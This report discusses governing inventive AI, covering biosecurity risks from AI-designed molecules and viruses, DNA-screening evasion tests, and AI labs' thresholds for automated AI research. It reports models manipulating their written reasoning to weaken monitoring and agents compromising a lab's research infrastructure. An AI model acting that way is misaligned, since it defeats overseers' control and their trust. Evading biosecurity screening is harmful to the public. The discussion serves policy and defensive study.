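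Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. More controversially, he argues that general protection would require much stronger global governance and policing that can stop people before they act. In the extreme case, everyone would wear a device that recorded them continuously, which he estimates would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that worldwide state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. People can accept the hypothesis without accepting this remedy, because Bostrom also describes narrower measures that give partial protection, such as background checks in some laboratories.

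### Why alignment may not be enough

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task and can act in the physical world. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that a deep understanding of nature is always dual-use. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks people could not have had the benefits without the danger.

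People will want AI that finds important truths, but the understanding needed to find them will also reveal dangerous ones. Someone then has to decide which truths the AI may share. A consumer company, an army and a group of open-source programmers will decide differently, and the methods used to make one model cautious also help others build a less cautious one. Nielsen adds that reality determines what counts as understanding nature, while people have to keep negotiating what counts as aligned. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones.

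A capable, well-aligned AI could foresee that a line of research was dangerous and decline to pursue it. That would protect people from the dangers it foresaw, as long as nobody else had a capable AI that would continue the research. Alignment would still matter even if there were no black balls, because a misaligned AI could do great harm with existing technology. Nielsen accepts that alignment may well be necessary but argues that it isn't enough, just as a swimmer probably needs strong arms to reach the Olympics but won't get there by training nothing else.

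Nielsen also makes a stronger claim, that much alignment work has increased the danger. His example is training chatbots on human ratings, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success and so helped set off a race to build more powerful AI. This claim is harder to accept than his main argument because it depends on how much the work sped up AI and on what people would have done with the extra time. Aligned systems could also help to build defences. Nielsen says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

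The reply he takes most seriously is that societies can deal with problems as they arise. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working in the short term, but not if new abilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt. People do sometimes recognize a black ball before drawing it. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Several researchers who had been working towards them published a warning and publicly gave up the work. Stopping was relatively easy because few people had the necessary skills, but capable AI could make those skills less scarce.

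### The arithmetic of repeated invention

Even a very small risk per invention can add up to a large one. Suppose that each invention has the same chance p of being ruinous, whatever the others turn out to be. The chance that at least one of n inventions is ruinous is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk grows as follows.

| Number of inventions | Chance that at least one is ruinous |
|---|---|
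| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

Nobody has measured p, and the result depends heavily on it. If p is 1 in a million, 10,000 inventions carry a risk of only 1%.

In this formula, the risk depends on how many inventions are made, not how quickly. Producing 10,000 inventions would bring a 63% risk whether it took a century or an AI did it in a year, but the faster pace would leave people less time to prepare between inventions. Slowing AI down therefore reduces the eventual risk only if people use the time to make later inventions safer.

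The formula assumes that inventions are independent, but they often come in families. Bostrom suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one brings others with it. Suppose that 10,000 inventions come in 1,000 families of ten, and each family has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruinous as a whole. Any single invention is as likely to be ruinous as before, but the chance of meeting at least one ruinous invention falls from 63% to 9.5%, because the dangerous inventions are concentrated in fewer families. This also makes it easier to know where to look for them.

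Uncertainty about p also links the inventions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls and a 50% chance that p is 2 in 10,000. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the risk over 10,000 inventions is 43%. If all 10,000 turned out safe, the chance that the urn contained no black balls would rise from 50% to 88%. Some philosophers would give that safe record less weight, because nobody would be around to count the inventions if one had destroyed everyone.

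The chance may not stay constant either. Several hundred new theorems add almost nothing to the danger, while a few experiments with viruses might add a lot. Inventions could also become more dangerous as technology gets more powerful. If p started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled after every 1,000 inventions, the risk over 4,000 inventions would be 78%, compared with 33% if p stayed the same. But p would fall if researchers learned to recognize and avoid dangerous subjects. Bostrom allows for this by supposing that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour.

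Finally, the formula leaves out inventions that protect people. Suppose the first 1,000 inventions include a defence that makes nine in ten of the remaining dangers harmless. The risk over all 10,000 then falls from 63% to 17%. The order matters because the same defence would reduce the risk very little if it came last.

### What AI has designed in chemistry and biology

In the best-known chemical case, a 2022 study, researchers took a model that normally designed medicines and rewarded it for predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). The researchers made none of the molecules and did not openly publish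 their structures.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out that the study showed how easily people could redirect such a model, not that the new molecules were toxic. A prediction can be wrong, and a person with a design still has to make the substance and use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not need new designs. Nielsen cites a historian's estimate that police found the cult with enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, yet its attacks killed dozens. So a lack of new molecules has probably not been the main obstacle for chemical weapons.

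In August 2026, a Stanford University team reported in *Science* that AI had designed complete, working phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视* (张, 2026), the team designed several hundred candidate genomes based on a well-studied phage, and 16 worked in the laboratory. Some performed as well as natural phages of the same kind, and some overcame the defences of two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original. Kovac notes in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the technique could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

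This is stronger evidence than the chemical study because the designs worked, but it doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The original phage is one of the simplest and best-understood viruses, and the team could test hundreds of candidates cheaply and safely on bacteria, which nobody could do with a human disease. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on biological AI models, reports concern that similar methods might work for small viruses that could cause pandemics, though that concern is about later systems.

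Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which use software to compare orders with known hazardous sequences. A team led by Microsoft tested whether AI could get around this check. The team used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, producing about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After its developers patched it, about 3% still got through. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that finding and distributing the fix took ten months of discreet work.

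The team made no proteins, so it couldn't tell whether the variants would have done any harm. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, studied the question in the laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that redesigned proteins with the right predicted shape did not necessarily still work, and concluded that existing tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. A 3% failure rate in a computer test therefore doesn't mean that 3% of attempts to make a working toxin would succeed.

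The patched software also did well in a more demanding test by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools performed robustly without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use such tools, but the team still expects current screening to become ineffective if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

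Attempts at misuse seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, says in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. The number is reassuring about ordinary crime, but it leaves out people whose orders went undetected or who didn't try because they expected a check. It is also little reassurance about a technology so destructive that a single success would be a catastrophe.

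### Conditions that fit the field

If danger varies this much between fields, one rule for all inventive AI would be too strict in most and too weak in a few. The table lists the point at which people could best intervene in some of these fields.

| Field | How an invention could do harm | Conditions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Rarely, for example by breaking a widely used code | Advance notice to those at risk |
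| Drug design | Someone makes a toxic molecule | Vetted access, checks on chemical suppliers |
| Virus and protein design | Someone turns a sequence into a living or active thing | Less hazardous training data, vetted access, screening of DNA orders |
| Software security | Someone runs an attack, with no physical step | Vetted access, time to repair flaws before release |

Leaving hazardous data out of training is the earliest safeguard, but two lines of experiment in 2025 produced different results on how well it works. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million words and word fragments, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this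 training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Those later safeguards can be very weak. In an experiment Nielsen describes, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

But the filtered models could still use hazardous information from a prompt or a search tool. Filtering is therefore much more useful for a model that works alone than for a research agent connected to the internet. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might work out more of the missing information.

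Results for models trained on genetic sequences were less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, from the family of models behind the phage work, had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 further training on human viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. But it scored only 0.6 in a test of recognizing mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Boyi Wei and colleagues also found that models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that some of it seemed to be present before any extra training. One possible reason is that viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms that remained in the data.

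Both studies tested predictions on a computer, so they don't show that anyone could use the retrained models to make a virus. But they show that excluding data protects much less once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then train it further. The phage team still recommends excluding sensitive viral sequences, as one safeguard among several.

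A drug-design model has to predict toxicity to avoid it. The 2022 researchers only had to reverse how their model used those predictions to make it favor toxic molecules. Removing the toxicity data would make such misuse harder, but it would also make the drugs the model designs more dangerous to patients.

Vetted access suits such cases better, because it preserves the knowledge but limits who can use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy. At one in a million, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, but a random group of 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including even one. Background checks could lower that chance further, although people who apply for access to dangerous tools are not a random sample. The number of people with access has to be cut this drastically to help much. Bostrom roughly estimates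 that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since one person is enough to cause it with the most powerful of them.

Some of the data and software from the DNA-screening study are available only to vetted users. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate need for them. This lets other researchers check the work without making all of it public. The restriction would fail if an approved user leaked the files or someone else repeated the research. Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap because of the second possibility.

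Screening at the point where a design becomes a physical object works whatever AI produced the design, even one whose owner has removed its safeguards. The paper *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or laws on screening DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system that keeps customers' orders private. The paper predicts that such checks will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for perhaps many years, though advances in protein design will gradually weaken them.

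To keep up, screening software would have to judge a sequence by what it does instead of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case, and argues that physics and chemistry limit the forms a working protein can take. Wittmann and colleagues say no such software is ready for use yet. No kind of screening would help with an invention made from ordinary materials, like Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and screening would do little if buyers could turn to suppliers that don't screen.

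### Developing protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Following it can help even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because a defence is worth more if it comes before the danger. Bostrom's examples include better monitoring of disease outbreaks as a beneficial technology and cheaper ways to enrich uranium as a dangerous one.

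Suppose a dangerous technology is three years away and the defence against it is five, which would leave people exposed for two years. If AI made both arrive twice as fast, the gap would shrink to one year. But AI may speed up design more than the manufacturing and installation that the defence requires. If the dangerous technology arrived after one year and the defence after four, the gap would grow to three years. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would shorten such gaps. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

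It can be hard to tell protective technology from dangerous technology. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might feel freer to strike first. Even vaccines could help an attacker, who could vaccinate their own side and then release the disease. Nielsen has found that well-informed people who dismiss such doubts as obvious nonsense often disagree about which answer is obvious. He suggests getting independent assessments and repeating them regularly, which is sensible but doesn't give regulators a simple list of permitted research.

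Markets won't supply all of this protection. Nielsen points out that airlines are very safe partly because crashes are immediate and visible and drive customers away. People who buy an AI-designed drug don't bear the harm that the same model might do to strangers years later, so the companies that sell the drug have much less reason to prevent that harm. Putting protection first would probably require public money or a rule that ties new abilities to progress on defence.

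### Whether defence needs the same knowledge

Critics of these conditions argue that defenders need the knowledge the conditions would restrict. The Microsoft-led team found the weakness in DNA screening by using AI to disguise proteins, as an attacker might. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* predicts that fixing the remaining weaknesses will also require the kind of AI that threatens to undermine screening. The same problem arises in medicine. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed proteins that attach to influenza and Covid-19 viruses and might lead to treatments. But according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more infectious. A ban on such models would take them away from researchers developing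 treatments, who are more likely to obey it than people who intend harm.

This is a strong argument against forbidding the knowledge altogether, but a weaker one against controlling who gets it first. The screening team needed dangerous designs to find the fault, but the public didn't, and suppliers had a patch before anyone outside the project could read about the problem. In the same NPR report, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomes the work but asks which vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. Besides any delay to new treatments, limiting access to a small group of approved researchers may mean missing flaws that a larger community would have noticed.

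Some defences don't require the dangerous knowledge. Good air filters remove airborne particles from a hospital ward, and protective masks block them, whether the virus evolved naturally or was designed on a computer, and nobody needs to know its genes. These defences could be in place before the first outbreak, while a vaccine has to wait until someone has identified the disease. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists AI models, DNA screening and outbreak surveillance as separate points at which people could reduce the risk. If each of three safeguards independently stopped 80% of threats, fewer than 1% would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one might also be better than average at defeating the others.

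## Could a restriction be defined and enforced?

A law restricting AI's inventive ability would have to define that ability, and inspectors would need a way to tell when a company had exceeded the limit. They couldn't inspect an AI's idea before the AI has it, the way software can screen a DNA order before anyone makes the molecule.

### Telling invention from ordinary problem-solving

Patent law has the best-known legal test of invention. An invention must be new and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Examiners apply this test by comparing a finished invention with earlier ones, and a decision often takes about two years. A regulator who wanted to restrict invention would have to decide before the AI had produced anything. The standard would also shift, because more results become obvious once everyone in a field has an AI that can find them.

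The formal definition of open-endedness wouldn't help a regulator, because the regulator would have to choose the observer and couldn't prove from any finite record of output that a system met the definition.

Even within a single task, it is hard to separate routine optimization from invention. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how slow the original code was, so they are a poor guide to real training runs. But a law against machine invention would have to specify at what point between 3 and 52 times faster routine optimization becomes invention.

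Nobody knows how to remove a model's inventive ability and leave its general competence intact. Developers can leave virology out of the training data, but inventive ability doesn't come from any particular body of text that they could leave out. They could train the model to refuse inventive requests, but that would require a definition of "inventive", which regulators lack. A request for faster billing software, for example, might lead to a standard technique or a new algorithm, and there is no way to tell which until the model has worked on the problem.

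A rule aimed at brilliant ideas could also miss the development that worries many people most, which is AI improving AI. Anthropic argues that major breakthroughs in AI, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI could do most of the work of improving AI without an idea that a patent examiner would recognize as an invention.

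### What a rule could measure instead

A limit inside the system, such as a program that blocks unsafe actions, may work well for the developer who installed it, but a law needs something an outsider can check. The table lists four candidates.

| What the rule limits | How an inspector could measure it | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Records of the system's permissions and of what it did without approval | Approving everything without reading it |
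| Length of task | Time the same work would take a skilled person | Splitting a long task into short ones |
| Computing power | Number of chips, running time and electricity use | Using more efficient methods or spreading the work over many sites |
| Field | The project's data, tools and stated purpose | Describing the work as something else |

Chinese and Western scientists proposed a limit on AI autonomy at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing organized by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. No AI would be allowed to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approved and helped. The rule avoids the word "invention", but it depends on the person having time to judge each request. In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organization worked about 25 hours for every eight-hour day a person worked. If someone had to approve each hour of agent work, each person would get a request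 about every 19 minutes. With ten times as many agents, a request would come about every two minutes, and approval would probably become a formality.

Task length is easier to state in a law, but it is a weak sign of danger. An agent could spend the equivalent of a month reorganizing a library catalogue without threatening anyone. Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips, but they may still not know what people are using the chips for.

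These measures are more useful in combination. For example, a rule could require an outside review before an AI works for more than a day without approval on training a model above a certain size. Inspectors could check each part of that rule. It wouldn't need to define invention, and it wouldn't affect mathematicians or drug designers. AI companies already measure how much of their own research AI does and have set conditions on it, so automated AI research is the best available test of whether such rules can work.

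### How much AI research AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to figures Anthropic published in June. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. It is measured in lines of code, so it doesn't reflect how important each line is. It may also be too low, because Anthropic can't attribute every line and some of the remainder is code that other programs generated. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

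Faster coding speeds up research only as much as the other steps allow. If AI made 80% of a project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would be about 3.6 times faster. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Choosing what to try next is closer to invention. Anthropic took 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. The best model from November 2025 scored 51%.

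Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time, but nobody knows the real mix. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same test, although a judge from the same model family could share their preferences.

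OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different measure. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), described this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a dead end still counts as a full workday.

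OpenAI also reported that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

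METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how fast AI itself is improving, which none of these figures directly measures. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. This uncertainty would make a legal threshold of 2 hard to apply.

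### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework that links certain AI abilities to certain precautions. The table summarizes their provisions on automated AI research.

| Framework and level | What crosses the threshold | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to about five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment tests, reported publicly |
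| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards during development, and a halt until they exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has been used to speed up AI progress substantially | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
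| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with security level 4 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times more efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. A year at double the pace would then be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase in pace, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

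Anthropic had trouble applying its own threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that the earlier threshold had been reached was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It then rewrote the policy, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count a case where AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but something else slowed progress enough that it didn't speed up overall. Anthropic decided not to count it.

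METR also disputed some of Anthropic's conclusions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

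On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that the company had met it. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has been done. But outsiders can't check the decision without the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has not made public.

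Anthropic's policy allows it to continue after crossing the threshold. The policy commits it to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, use other AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test Claude's alignment. It also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, including strong arguments that outsiders, insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to those stricter measures on its own.

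Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

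OpenAI's highest threshold is harder to reach than Anthropic's but has stricter consequences. Progress at twice the old speed would meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's is set at five times. Once a model is rated Critical, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't specify which safeguards would be adequate. A promise to halt until safeguards are adequate is weak if the company decides afterwards what counts as adequate.

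Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) regulates the use of a model more than its creation. Before anyone uses a model at either level to automate AI research, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable with the help of a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess. Further development requires only adequate security. The security levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND, and level 4 involves isolating the model's weights from the rest of the company's systems. Google DeepMind emphasizes that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4, because thieves could otherwise steal a similar model from a company with weaker security.

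### What outside assessors may see

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report with only legally required cuts, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because the November decision concerned future models.

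METR's work shows the value of such access. Its team saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The team could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a real danger, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the assessment. But removing the evidence also means that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is only a limited improvement.

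The other frameworks provide for less outside scrutiny. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if one of its models poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes several changes in the latest version but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

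Company frameworks show that people can write conditions for automated AI research without defining creativity. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can enforce those conditions, because each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and may change the threshold when it gets close.

### Proposals to slow down or stop

Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. In its June article, it said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree beforehand on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that cheated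 could take the lead.

These terms are reasonable, but they let each company wait for the others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized Anthropic for racing in the meantime towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

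Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a slowdown. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

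Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He wants frameworks like those of OpenAI and Anthropic to become mandatory standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they have learned to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, people who want to postpone such AI until there is a theory of minds may need some of it to develop that theory.

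Pachocki's own company, OpenAI, illustrates the difficulty. It directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, yet he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. He considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for building smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. It is less circular if the dangerous systems will exist whatever OpenAI does, but each company can make the same argument about the others.

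In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping computing power by law at 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ calculations per second for running it. He mainly wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. His proposal would leave room for a great deal of machine invention, because a system that was brilliant at designing proteins but had no autonomy or general knowledge could still be legal.

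Large computers are fairly easy to find. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so it would take about 100,000 of them to reach Aguirre's limit for running a model. At full load, the chips alone would use about 70 megawatts, which a power company would notice. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach the training limit in about 290 days.

The limit would become looser as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, after three years a legal training run could achieve what would have taken 27 times the limit when the law passed. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that makes training more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would restrict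 such research and ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the treaty's limit to train, by outside estimates.

A restriction on research is also hard to define, because an inspector has to decide which ideas about algorithms are too dangerous to pursue. But the draft treaty is narrower than a ban on machine invention, since it covers only research that makes AI more capable.

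Existing law touches on recursive self-improvement but does not forbid it. An introductory passage of the European Union's AI Act mentions the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Internal use matters because an AI can work on its successor for months before the public sees either of them. But these rules mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, and let them decide whether to proceed.

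In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the probability of danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or legally required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement is more dependable than willingness, because a company that is about to sell shares or lose its lead has strong reasons to decide that nothing looks wrong.

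### What competition does to a restriction

A restriction on the leading companies helps only while others remain behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

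METR reported in November that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of three months is therefore worth a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8.

If the best closed model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 18 hours, the best open-weight model could complete tasks that take about ten. This is a rough estimate, because Raschka's scores cover many subjects and METR's tasks are mostly software. The companies' unreleased models may also be further ahead.

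If all closed developers stopped, open-weight developers continuing at the same pace would catch up in about three months. They might slow down if they had been learning from the closed models' output. But a one-year pause covering only American companies would probably end with someone else in the lead. It would give safety researchers more time with the models they already had, but do little to limit the most capable AI in the world. Nobody can recall published weights, so a law has to apply to open-weight developers before they publish.

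The small gap also weakens Anthropic's promise to delay development while it is clearly ahead. With rivals three months behind, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that none of them would soon build a comparable model.

Restrictions can fail inside a single company too. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure computers because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, researchers used a further 59% less computing power for this kind of training on Astra-class models, but they used 17% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

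These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction moved a risky model into a safer environment, as OpenAI intended. If the aim had been to slow AI research, the restriction would have achieved almost nothing. A law with that aim would have to limit total computing power or specify how companies may use the chips they free up.

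### Two precedents from biology

Scientists have stopped promising research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into a form that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety measures that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

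The moratorium was narrow and lasted only seven months. A biologist could tell whether an experiment was on the list, because the list described physical procedures. Few laboratories could do the work, and many relied on the same public funders, who could withdraw their money. Nobody was selling a product yet. Scientists also knew a meeting would follow, so they were not giving up the research forever.

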